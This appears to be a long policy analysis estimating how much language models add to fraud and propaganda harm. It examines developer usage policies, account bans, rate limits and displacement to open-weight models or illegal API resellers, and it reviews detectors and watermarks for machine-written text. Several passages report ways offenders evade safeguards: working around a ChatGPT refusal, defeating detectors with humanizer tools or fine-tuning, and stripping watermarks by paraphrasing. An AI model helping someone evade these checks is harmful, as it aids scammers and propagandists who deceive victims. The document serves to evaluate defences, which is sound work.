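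Suppose that offenders would have made the same number of attempts anyway. Without models, every attempt would succeed at the ordinary rate, and we can count the resulting harm as 1. With models, the ordinary attempts cause harm of 1 − p and the others cause pR, which adds up to 1 + p(R − 1). The attributable fraction is the excess divided by the total:

> attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

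Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how much lung cancer smoking causes. If models write half of all scam messages, and those messages succeed twice as often as ordinary ones, two-thirds of victims fall for a machine-written message. But only a third of the harm would disappear without the models, because half of the victims of machine-written messages would have fallen for an ordinary one. If R is 1, the fraction is zero, even if models write every message.

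### Business email compromise as an example

Hao and colleagues estimated that models wrote 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025, and the FBI received reports of $3.05 billion in losses from this fraud that year. We have no value of R for this fraud, so we have to use one from ordinary phishing. The click rates that Czybik and colleagues recorded in Braunschweig give very different values of R depending on which emails we compare.

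| Emails compared | R | Attributable fraction | Share of reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model or by an expert | 0.4 | −9% | −$270m |
| Generic, by a model or by a human | 0.9 | −1% | −$40m |
| No difference | 1 | 0% | $0 |
| Personalised by a model or generic, to people with public information | 1.8 | 10% | $300m |
| Personalised by a model or generic, to anyone | 2.6 | 18% | $550m |

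The top estimate, about half a billion dollars, uses the trial's headline click rates of 10.0% and 3.9%. The fairer comparison, among people with public information, gives an R of 1.8, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.5. That range corresponds to losses of $100 million to $530 million.

A fraudster who replaced an expert's emails with a model's would get fewer clicks per email, and would only do so to save time or to send many more emails. The formula leaves out both the time saved and the extra emails, so the negative figures don't mean that models protect anyone.

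Complaints that mention AI account for only $30.3 million of the losses, about an eighteenth of the top estimate, but that estimate could still be right. If R is 2.6, people who received machine-written messages lost about $900 million, including money they would have lost anyway, and those who mentioned AI account for at most 3% of that. If R is 1, recipients lost about $430 million, and the share is at most 7%. Either share is plausible because victims seldom recognise machine-written messages. These complaints therefore can't show whether the models added half a billion dollars to losses or nothing.

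### Four doubtful assumptions

The estimate treats clicks as losses, although the average complaint about business email compromise reports a loss of about $123,000. If the extra people who click because of a personal detail are also the most likely to back out before paying that much, R is lower for losses than for clicks.

The estimate also assumes that the mail a filter caught is representative. If models help messages get past filters, models write more than 14% of what reaches inboxes. At 30%, with R at 1.8, the estimate would almost double to about $575 million. But counting messages gives a mass mailing far more weight than a careful attack on one firm. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda's figure that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If business email compromise is similarly uneven, and models mostly write the careless messages,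 their share of the money lost could be far below 14%.

A third assumption is that results from a university apply to company accounts departments. A scammer who poses as a firm's supplier has already tailored the message, so a model probably improves it less than it improved the trial's generic emails, and perhaps not at all. However, the trial used small models. If a current model matched the human expert's click rate of 24.2%, R would be about 4 compared with generic emails, and the estimate would exceed $900 million.

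Finally, the calculation assumes that every machine-written message is personalised. Hao and colleagues found that attackers mainly used models for polishing and rewording, and fluent writing alone brought no extra clicks in Braunschweig. If a quarter of the machine-written messages were personalised and the rest worked no better than ordinary ones, the estimate would fall from $550 million to $160 million with R at 2.6, or from $300 million to $80 million with R at 1.8. For 2025, a figure below $300 million therefore seems more likely than $500 million, provided models didn't change the number of attempts.

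### More scams, or the same scams for less

Cheaper writing may lead offenders to make attempts they would otherwise have skipped. To allow for this, let s be the share of the model's attempts that offenders would have made anyway by other means. The harm without models is then 1 − p + ps, and the formula becomes:

> share of harm the models add = p(R − s) / (1 + p(R − 1))

When s is 1, models only replace other ways of writing, and this equals the attributable fraction. When s is 0, every machine-written message is extra. In that case, models would add 14% of business email compromise losses, or about $430 million, even if their messages worked no better than other messages. With R at 1.8, they would add 22%, or about $680 million. These are upper limits, because some of the extra messages would reach people another gang would have robbed anyway.

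For business email compromise, s is probably close to 1, because writing was never a large part of the cost. At the Braunschweig expert's seven minutes per email, 1,000 tailored emails take about 117 hours, or roughly $4,000 at average American wages. One success at the average reported loss would pay for that 30 times over. The average overstates what a typical success brings in, since people who lose little are less likely to complain, but a gang could earn much less and still afford a writer. A model makes more difference to someone who couldn't otherwise produce a convincing business email in English. Even so, reported losses from this fraud rose only slightly between 2023 and 2025, so there is no sign that many new scammers have taken it up.

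Conversation takes up most of the labour in romance-baiting scams, but models can save that labour without adding victims. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 260 of 300 people did the chatting. If a model let the managers keep the same number of victims with half the chatting staff, they would no longer have to house and guard 130 people. Their profits would rise, but victims would lose no more money than before. The syndicate might spend the savings on expansion, but that would be a separate effect and would take time to appear.

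The work was already fairly cheap. One survivor said workers were given scripts to copy and paste. The syndicates also had expenses that a model doesn't remove, such as $70 to $100 for each identity document used to set up profiles, or a little over $200 for a copy of an investment website.

Translation is a more likely source of new victims. Insiders said workers used models to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, so compounds may now be able to target people they couldn't talk to before. If so, losses should have risen faster where those languages are spoken than in places the compounds could already reach. Police and banks in those countries could check this, although they would have to allow for changes in reporting.

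### Why scammers turn people away

Models could also increase the number of victims by making it worthwhile to talk to less promising targets. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why scammers don't pursue everyone they could. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but answering replies takes work, which is wasted if the person chats for a week and then backs out. A story about stolen Nigerian millions puts off nearly everyone who would eventually become suspicious. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but so many of the others would waste the scammer's time that profits would fall.

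Herley treats this as a classification problem. Suppose a successful conversation earns the scammer a net gain of G and a failed one costs C. Pursuing someone is worthwhile if their chance of paying, multiplied by G, exceeds their chance of not paying, multiplied by C. This is the same as requiring that:

> chance of paying > C / (G + C)

The scammer can't observe that chance directly, so they rank people by clues such as their job or how eagerly they reply. As they go further down the ranking, they find more victims, but each new one takes more failed conversations to find. They should stop when finding one more victim takes G/C failed conversations.

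In one of Herley's examples, 1% of the population would pay, G is nine times C, and the scammer can tell a randomly chosen payer from a randomly chosen non-payer 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy then reaches only 34% of the people who would pay. In another example, payers are ten times as common, and the scammer pursues 82% of them. An elevenfold fall in the cost of conversation has the same effect on these percentages as the rise in the number of payers, so we can use them to see what happens when talking gets cheaper. For a population of a million:

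| | Original cost | Cost cut elevenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 3,400 of 10,000 | 8,200 of 10,000 |
| Failed conversations | 12,900 | 180,200 |
| Profit, in units of the original cost of a failure | 17,700 | 57,200 |

The number of victims more than doubles, although the scammer is no more persuasive and no better at choosing targets. An estimate based only on R would miss this increase. Profit more than triples, so an estimate based on profit would overstate the growth in harm.

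Cheap conversation also removes much of the financial risk. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail, which would leave the scammer $20,000 in debt with no way of knowing whether to continue. People with little money therefore have to pick only the most likely targets or stay out of the business. At 1.5 cents per attempt, 1,000 failures would cost $15.

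Squire paid roughly 1.5 cents per conversation in the simulated furniture scam, with models playing both sides. If a human scammer took ten minutes per conversation and earned $2.25 an hour, each conversation would cost about 38 cents. With a $70 delivery fee at stake, the human would need at least a one in 190 chance of being paid to cover that cost, while the model would need only a one in 4,700 chance. This comparison leaves out the cost of the seller's account and listing, which moderators may remove at any time. If those cost a dollar per buyer, switching from the human to the model would reduce the total cost by only about a quarter.

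In romance-baiting, most targets who drop out do so before a senior colleague takes over, so nearly all the effort wasted on them is spent chatting. A model could in principle reduce that effort considerably. But up to 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Workers also had to find out each target's job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue. The team would have had less reason to screen targets this way if conversation had become almost free. Model prices have probably fallen since then, so new interviews could show whether scammers now keep talking to people they used to drop.

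Scammers would probably still do some screening even if models handled every conversation. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which proposes wasting automated scammers' computing budgets with long tasks, expects operators to end conversations whose expected return no longer covers the computing cost. This is Herley's rule with a lower threshold. Herley's model also assumes a single attacker. If every gang widens its pool of targets at once, they will compete for many of the same people, and total losses will rise by less than the table suggests.

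### Do scammers who buy AI earn more?

Some scam operations pay for AI tools in cryptocurrency, and these payments appear on the blockchain, a public record of transactions. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), submitted to the US Senate, presents figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments and sells its data to banks and governments. Operations with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million, 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others. These revenue figures measure what victims paid, not what the scammers saved on labour.

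Selection could easily explain the gap, because a large, well-funded operation buys more of everything. We can check this against the testimony's figures for other purchases. Scams that used phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. Fake profiles are very unlikely to multiply revenue by 238, so most of that difference must come from the kind of operation that buys them. We have no reason to think the AI comparison avoids this problem. Large operations also make more transactions, which gives Chainalysis more chances to connect them to a vendor.

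But many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so the comparison group includes AI users, and the estimate would understate any real benefit. The vendors also sell face-swapping and deepfake software, so even an accurate figure wouldn't isolate the effect of text.

Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first explanation better. Operations linked to AI vendors received 35.1 transfers a day on average, compared with 3.89 for the others, and their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the operations linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it gives no sign that people sent more money at a time.

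The slow growth of total revenue is another reason to doubt that AI itself multiplies a scam operation's takings by 4.5. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion in 2025 and over $12 billion in each of the past five years, so the total has grown by at most about 42%. If half of all operations had adopted AI and multiplied their takings by 4.5 as a result, the total would have grown by 175%. Enforcement or falling demand might have offset some growth, but probably not that much.

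Chainalysis could run a better test with its own data, because the blockchain records when each payment was made. It could check whether an operation's revenue was already rising before its first payment to an AI vendor, in which case AI didn't start the rise. It could also compare the change in revenue after that payment with the change at operations that had been growing at the same rate but bought something else that month.

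### What to measure next

Better data on R would do the most to narrow the estimate for business email compromise. With p at 14%, raising R from 1 to 2.6 raises the estimate from zero to $550 million. With R at 1.8, raising p from 10% to 20% raises it only from about $220 million to $410 million. If R is 1, p makes no difference.

Banks and email providers could measure the effect on losses directly, without relying on clicks. They would collect the emails behind several hundred confirmed thefts, along with a large random sample of similar fraudulent emails that reached inboxes but earned nothing. They would then run the same detector on both sets and correct for its mistakes. Because successful attempts are rare, the attributable fraction is approximately:

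> (machine-written share of emails that led to losses − machine-written share of the others) / (1 − machine-written share of the others)

If models wrote 14% of the emails that led to losses and 14% of the others, the estimated share of thefts they added would be zero. If they wrote 29% of the emails that led to losses and 14% of the others, it would be about 17%. With 500 emails that led to losses, the margin of error from chance alone would be about five percentage points either way, and the detector's mistakes would widen it. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this fraud in 2025, so finding 500 victims who kept the email should be possible. Weighting each email by the amount stolen would give the share of money instead of the share of thefts, though a few very large thefts could largely determine the result.

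Skilled gangs may adopt models sooner, which would make the models look more effective than they are. The best comparison would therefore be between machine-written and human-written emails from the same gang.

None of this would show how many attempts offenders make only because models make writing easy. Investigators would need the offenders' own records to measure that. Chat logs seized from a scam compound could show how many people each worker talked to before and after the compound began using ChatGPT, and how quickly workers gave up on doubtful targets.

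## Usage policies, account bans and rate limits at the model developer

When an AI company closes a scammer's account, the scammer may give up, lose a morning, or carry on with another model. The company's count of banned accounts rises by one in every case, but the number of people robbed may not change at all. Four questions help to judge this or any other countermeasure:

1. Did it reduce harm, such as money lost, or only something easier to count, such as closed accounts?
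2. What would have happened without it?
3. How much of the harm came back through another model, account or method?
4. What did it cost honest users?

Suppose a developer bans a gang that had been scamming 100 people a month, and the gang scams 60 the next month. Similar gangs that kept their accounts went from 100 victims to 90 over the same period, so the ban probably explains 30 of the 40 fewer victims. If the banned gang also scammed another 20 people under a new name, the ban's net effect is 10 fewer victims.

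### How developers enforce their rules

Users accept a written policy when they open an account. The policy gives the company grounds to act, though it can't stop anyone by itself. Under its *Usage Policy*, for example, Anthropic may warn users, slow down their access, or suspend or close their accounts.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal comes before the offender has any text to send, but the model can judge only what it sees in the conversation. One scam network that OpenAI banned invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. Its members mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims. A real law firm might make the same request, so a model could still help this network even if it refused every request that was openly for a scam.

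Monitoring can catch patterns that a single conversation doesn't reveal. Someone who writes as lawyers from six different firms is much more suspicious than someone who asks for one translation. Some offenders are easier to spot, such as the users in a Cambodian romance scam who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI at first relied more on checks in advance. Developers had to register their applications, and early rules prohibited tools that generated tweets. OpenAI ended registration in November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026).

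Monitoring can also harm honest users, because so few conversations break the rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.002% of American conversations with Claude (20 in a million) violated the company's election policies. If a monitor caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged one honest conversation in 1,000, about 98% of its flags would be mistakes. Developers therefore need to have people review flags before closing accounts. They also need to give users a way to appeal, which OpenAI offers.

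Identity checks make a closed account harder to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface (API). Developers can also cap how many requests an account makes, or share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, to help other companies look for the same people.

### Fraud and political persuasion in current policies

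The main developers all prohibit fraud. OpenAI bans deceit, scams, spam and impersonation. Anthropic's more detailed list includes phishing websites and forged identity documents. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans fraud and scams, as well as misleading claims about democratic processes when those claims are meant to deceive.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about honest political persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if a person reviews each message and nothing in it is false. Anthropic also used to ban campaign content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced that ban with narrower rules against deception, disruption and voter targeting. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic also dropped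 its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting in November 2026.

| May a campaign use the model for this? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a speech that the candidate will give | Yes | Yes |
| Writing mass emails to voters | No | Yes, unless they deceive |
| Choosing which voter gets which message | No | No blanket ban |
| Inventing supporters or testimonials | No | No |

OpenAI says its limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic loosened its broad ban after users complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Neither company has shown that its rule changed how many people propagandists deceive. But OpenAI's stricter rule clearly hurts honest users. A council candidate with no staff can't use ChatGPT to write to voters, while a richer opponent can hire a consultant.

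Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines rules on deceptive campaigns that had been scattered across several sections. The combined rule covers commercial as well as political deception, and includes building tools for such campaigns. Anthropic had found state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, so the update mainly makes the rule clearer.

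Developers also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could plausibly result.

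OpenAI's approach relies on catching misuse after release, which fails if offenders stay hidden. Google DeepMind instead tries to predict harm from tests, but these can overstate a chatbot's effect in everyday use, as Velez and colleagues' covert trial suggests. A threshold for persuasion would be more useful if it included estimated exposure as well as effect size.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

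In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month, and ChatGPT refused. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The proposed campaign had six parts, including hostile online comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right links.

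At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered all of the original six themes except Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. On several sites, OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes that didn't appear to come from its models. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers, though we don't know whether those models helped plan this campaign.

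The campaign reached almost nobody. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video in the campaign had more than four views. We can't attribute this to the refusal, because the operators carried out most of the plan anyway. Platforms may have done more to limit the campaign's reach, since the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

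The refusal may have delayed the campaign by up to two weeks, but there is no sign that it reduced the harm. But this case can't show how often refusals fail. OpenAI only learned that the operators had gone ahead because the user came back and described what they had done. If another propagandist gave up after a refusal, OpenAI would see only a user who stopped asking, so successful refusals are much harder to find than failed ones.

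The case also shows a drawback of banning people immediately. Because the account was still open at the end of October, OpenAI learned which hashtags the operators were using and could search for them elsewhere. If OpenAI had closed it after the first request, investigators would have known much less about the campaign.

### Why ban counts don't measure harm

By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks in about 20 months, including networks of propagandists, scammers and hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It devotes about 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the page counts don't measure how much harm each kind of misuse does.

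Even a complete count of bans would be hard to interpret, because the number can rise when a developer gets better at detecting abuse, when more people abuse its models, or when banned users open new accounts. A gang that opens one account a day and loses it the same day adds 365 bans a year, but may defraud as many people as before.

To measure the harm a ban prevented, we'd also need to know how much it reduced the number of victims and for how long, which a count of disrupted networks leaves out. The Cambodian romance scam sent men who clicked on its advertisements to an automated receptionist, and then to human staff who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but that estimate relies on what the scammers typed, which the company couldn't verify. Suppose the true number was 300 a month, or ten a day.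 If the ban halved that number for four days, until the gang found another model, it spared 20 people, some of whom the gang may have robbed later. If the number stayed halved, the ban would spare 1,800 people in a year.

A low rate of violations is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's estimate of 0.002% came from an analysis of 250,000 conversations, so it represents at most about five conversations. The rate may be low because offenders expected Claude to refuse and stayed away, because they used another model, or because there were few of them. The estimate also covers only the consumer app, and an operation that automates its messages would probably use the API.

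### What monitoring costs a propagandist

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much monitoring could raise the cost of producing propaganda. Reports and job advertisements from Russian troll farms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post costs an average of 44 cents over these ranges.

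With a model, workers review drafts and discard the bad ones. Musser assumed that they review two to ten times as fast as they write, in which case the model starts to save money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. Monitoring adds a further cost, because each draft might lead to a ban:

> cost per usable post = (review + computing + chance of detection × cost of a ban) / usable share of drafts

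Musser assumed that getting around a ban takes half an hour to two hours of work, which costs about $7 on average. With average values for the other inputs, ten million posts would cost the following amounts.

| How the propagandist produces the posts | Cost before any bans |
|---|---|
| Workers write every post | $4.4 million |
| Developer's own model, 75% of drafts usable | $1.3 million |
| Open-weight model, 70% of drafts usable | $1.4 million |

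If the only alternative is writing by hand, monitoring can add about $3 million to the propagandist's costs before they stop using the model. The developer would have to detect about 4% of drafts to reach that point, so an account would last for 25 drafts on average. If the open-weight model is available, the propagandist will switch to it once bans add about $100,000, which requires detecting only 0.1% of drafts. Monitoring can therefore drive propagandists off a developer's model quite easily without making their propaganda much more expensive.

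Musser gives a higher maximum of $740,000 for this second case, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula. It also conflicts with Musser's finding that monitoring adds less than $250,000 when the open-weight model is 90% as reliable as the developer's. Here the open-weight model is 93% as reliable, so switching should cost even less. Either way, the cost is far below $3 million.

These costs cover only writing. If distribution costs more than writing, as Kapoor and colleagues think, monitoring by the developer would raise an operation's total cost by an even smaller proportion.

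### Limits on requests

There is almost no direct evidence on whether request limits reduce fraud or propaganda. Musser mentions them only in a footnote. Developers also have other reasons to set these limits, such as sharing out computing capacity.

Czybik and colleagues needed about 3,300 personalised emails for the Braunschweig phishing trial, which gives a sense of how strict a rate limit would have to be. Developers change their limits often, but in 2025 Anthropic's lowest paid API tier allowed 50 requests a minute. If each email took ten requests, to read search results, write a profile and so on, one account could generate them all in about 11 hours. A separate limit on the amount of text might extend that to a few days.

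The developer would have to cap requests at about 1,100 a day to make the job take a month. An honest company that used the model to answer customers or write software could easily exceed that. The researchers ran open-weight models themselves, so they didn't need a developer's servers. A limit on requests barely affects criminals who reuse one generic email, but limits on sending affect them much more.

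Request limits may work better in combination with bans and identity checks. Musser's approach suggests a way to see this:

> account cost per message = cost of a new account / (messages allowed per day × days until a ban)

Suppose a developer allows 100 messages a day, a new account costs $7 in labour, and an identity check adds $100. The $100 is the most that scam compounds paid for an identity document in Gressel and colleagues' interviews.

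| | Ban after 30 days | Ban after one day |
|---|---|---|
| No identity check | 0.2 cents per message | 7 cents per message |
| Identity check | 3.6 cents per message | $1.07 per message |

A message costs more than the 44 cents a propagandist would pay a person to write it only when all three measures are combined. The resulting cost of $1.07 wouldn't deter someone who writes to a few hundred firms in the hope of diverting a $100,000 invoice, but it would deter people who want tens of thousands of comments, unless they could use an open-weight model without an account.

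### Displacement, and what bans can still achieve

Offenders who lose an account can switch to an open model or buy access from an illegal reseller. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted hacking since September. It said attackers were working faster and at lower cost largely because of widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

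The NCSC's warning is about hacking, not scam messages, and it doesn't show how many attackers switched because of a ban. But it shows that criminals already use both routes for harder work than writing emails. Scammers can use much weaker models than hackers need, so they can probably switch more easily after a ban.

Developers cannot monitor or block people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Resellers, however, pass their customers' requests on to the developer's model, so the developer can still read them and may be able to cut off many offenders by banning one reseller. That ban could also cut off honest customers, and monitoring is harder when one account mixes requests from many people. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for platforms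 that give other people direct access to its models.

Defenders of bans can fairly argue that displacement is rarely complete, partly because offenders differ in skill. Musser calculated that paying $600 to adapt an open-weight model would be worthwhile only for an operation needing more than about 130,000 posts, assuming the developer detected 0.1% of drafts. Smaller operations would do better to keep replacing their accounts. Open-weight models have improved a lot since 2023 and may need no adapting, so the threshold is probably much lower today.

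Convenience may also keep some operators on a developer's hosted model. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages, apparently because nobody had checked the text. People that careless might not bother to set up their own model. The Cambodian scammers asked ChatGPT how to connect their website to OpenAI's API, but another chatbot could help them connect it to an open-weight model instead.

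Investigations that lead to bans also produce useful information. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the cases in its September report to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing information may do more good than the ban itself if a platform can use a list of hashtags and web addresses to remove a whole network. To measure that benefit, we'd need to know how many accounts the platforms removed because of the information, and how many of those they would have found anyway. In the Japanese case, platforms had removed nearly 200 accounts months before OpenAI published its findings, though OpenAI may have shared some findings privately before then.

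Developers and platforms could measure displacement together. After a developer bans a scam network, platforms could track the network's advertisements and accounts for three months and compare them with those of similar networks not yet banned. If the banned network's activity recovered within a week, the ban would have achieved little beyond the intelligence gathered. If activity stayed lower for all three months and victims' complaints about the network also fell, that would be good evidence of reduced harm. The comparison would miss networks that started again under new names, so developers would also have to check whether the banned network's web addresses, payment details or scripts turned up in accounts at other AI companies.

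## Detecting machine-written text and detecting scams

A developer can monitor only its own models, but anyone who receives a message can run it through a detector, whichever model wrote it. Some detectors are built to identify machine-written text, and others to identify fraud or false claims. People often confuse these tasks, but machine-written text can be harmless, like a party invitation drafted with ChatGPT, and a scam can be human-written, like one pasted from a ten-year-old template.

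### A million emails

Suppose a mail provider handles a million emails, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and language models wrote half of the fraudulent emails and a tenth of the honest ones. The table compares a perfect authorship detector with one that recognises 90% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It also includes three scam detectors, which all catch 92% of the fraudulent emails but differ in how many honest ones they flag.

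| Detector | Fraudulent emails flagged | Honest emails flagged | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, no errors | 5,000 | 99,000 | 4.8% |
| Authorship, some errors | 4,550 | 98,010 | 4.4% |
| Scam, flags 10% of honest emails | 9,200 | 99,000 | 8.5% |
| Scam, flags 1% of honest emails | 9,200 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Scam, flags 0.1% of honest emails | 9,200 | 990 | 90% |

A provider that blocked every machine-written email would stop half the fraud but also block 99,000 honest emails. Improving the authorship detector wouldn't help, because a model wrote them.

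The strength of a flag as evidence of fraud depends on how much more often fraudsters use models than honest senders do. Here they use them five times as often, so a correct flag raises the odds of fraud from 1:99 to 5:99. If both groups used models equally often, a flag would be no evidence of fraud. Hao and colleagues estimated that models wrote 14% of business email compromise scams. If models write a larger share of honest business email, a machine-written email is less likely than average to be one of these scams.

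Detectors also flag text that people wrote themselves and then asked a model to tidy. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, then tested two leading commercial detectors. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the improved abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on when the originals were published. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The instructions allowed more rewriting than a grammar check would, but many people ask a chatbot for the same thing before sending an important email.

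### How detectors recognise a model's writing

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and tends to choose a likely one. People's word choices are less predictable, and how predictable they are varies more through a text. Some detectors therefore use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. Others are neural networks trained on examples of human and machine writing. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on predictability, while Pangram is a trained network.

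In June 2026 Epoch AI tested both detectors and a third, Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught nearly everything that three leading models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models first read five passages by one author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch.

Offenders can also use "humanizers", tools that rewrite a model's text to get past detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tried one, StealthGPT, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, and Karr and colleagues tried another, Undetectable AI.

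| Machine-written text | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% |
| Imitation of an author (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% |
| Rewritten by StealthGPT (Jabarian and Imas) | 0–5% | 26–77% |
| Rewritten by Undetectable AI (Karr and colleagues) | over 96% | about 96% |

Pangram withstood one humanizer in 2025 but failed almost completely against another in 2026. The texts differed too, but a buyer can't assume that a detector that resists one humanizer will resist the next. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, though that would matter less to a scammer than to a scientist.

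Short texts give detectors less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed up to 44% of machine-written text and Pangram up to 22%, although those worst results come from only about nine news snippets per model. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

Social media posts are short too, and an offender can train a model to imitate them. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on ordinary tweets, which took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26 per model. GPTZero classified 94.5% of posts correctly when the machine-written ones came from standard GPT-4o, but did no better than chance when they came from the fine-tuned version. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. Even a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's own posts reached only 72%. A defender wouldn't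 normally have those posts, since someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has no reason to share it.

False alarms are rarer than they used to be. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. But a detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean over 5,000 false alarms among the honest, human-written emails in the example. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts the rate for the company's detector at about 1 in 10,000, or roughly 90 of those emails.

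These low false-positive rates count only clear verdicts of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Including "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half anew before each word, and nudges the model towards words in one half. Anyone with the key can later check for the watermark by counting the favoured words.

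A person writing a 200-word email would use about 100 favoured words by chance. Fewer than one in ten million such emails would contain 140 or more, so a count that high is strong evidence of the watermark. In a 20-word text message, the same proportion is 14 favoured words, and a person would use at least that many about 6% of the time. The watermark also needs some freedom in the choice of words, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, points out that factual answers and computer code leave too little.

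Paraphrasing can remove a watermark by replacing the words it favours. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), it removed every detectable watermark for two designs and 58 of 59 for SynthID, the design that Google uses. The test used a research toolkit's version of SynthID, which detected only 20% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, so Google's own system may detect more of them at that stage. *VOW* (2026) similarly reports that none of the watermarks it tested remained reliably detectable after a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrased the text.

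Some watermarks put the pattern in the meaning of whole sentences. These survive paraphrasing better but take more computation. According to the survey, robust watermarks are also easier to forge, so someone could add one to a genuine statement to make it look machine-written.

Offenders may not need to remove a watermark from their text. *Look It Up* (2026) tested a watermark for short texts against edits to 10% of the words, with some success. It did not test heavy paraphrasing, because an attacker capable of that could often generate a new text without a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that chooses the words and can leave the watermark out. Mail providers that blocked watermarked text would therefore mostly block legitimate senders.

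A provenance record states where a file came from, such as which program created it and who edited it. The publisher signs the record with a cryptographic key so that software can check whether anyone has changed the file. This works for text of any length. But a scammer can remove the record by copying the words into a new email, without paraphrasing them, and text from a scammer's own open-weight model won't have one. A valid record can help a newspaper or an election office prove that a statement is genuine, but readers can infer very little from a missing record as long as most honest text has none.

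### Detecting the scam instead of the author

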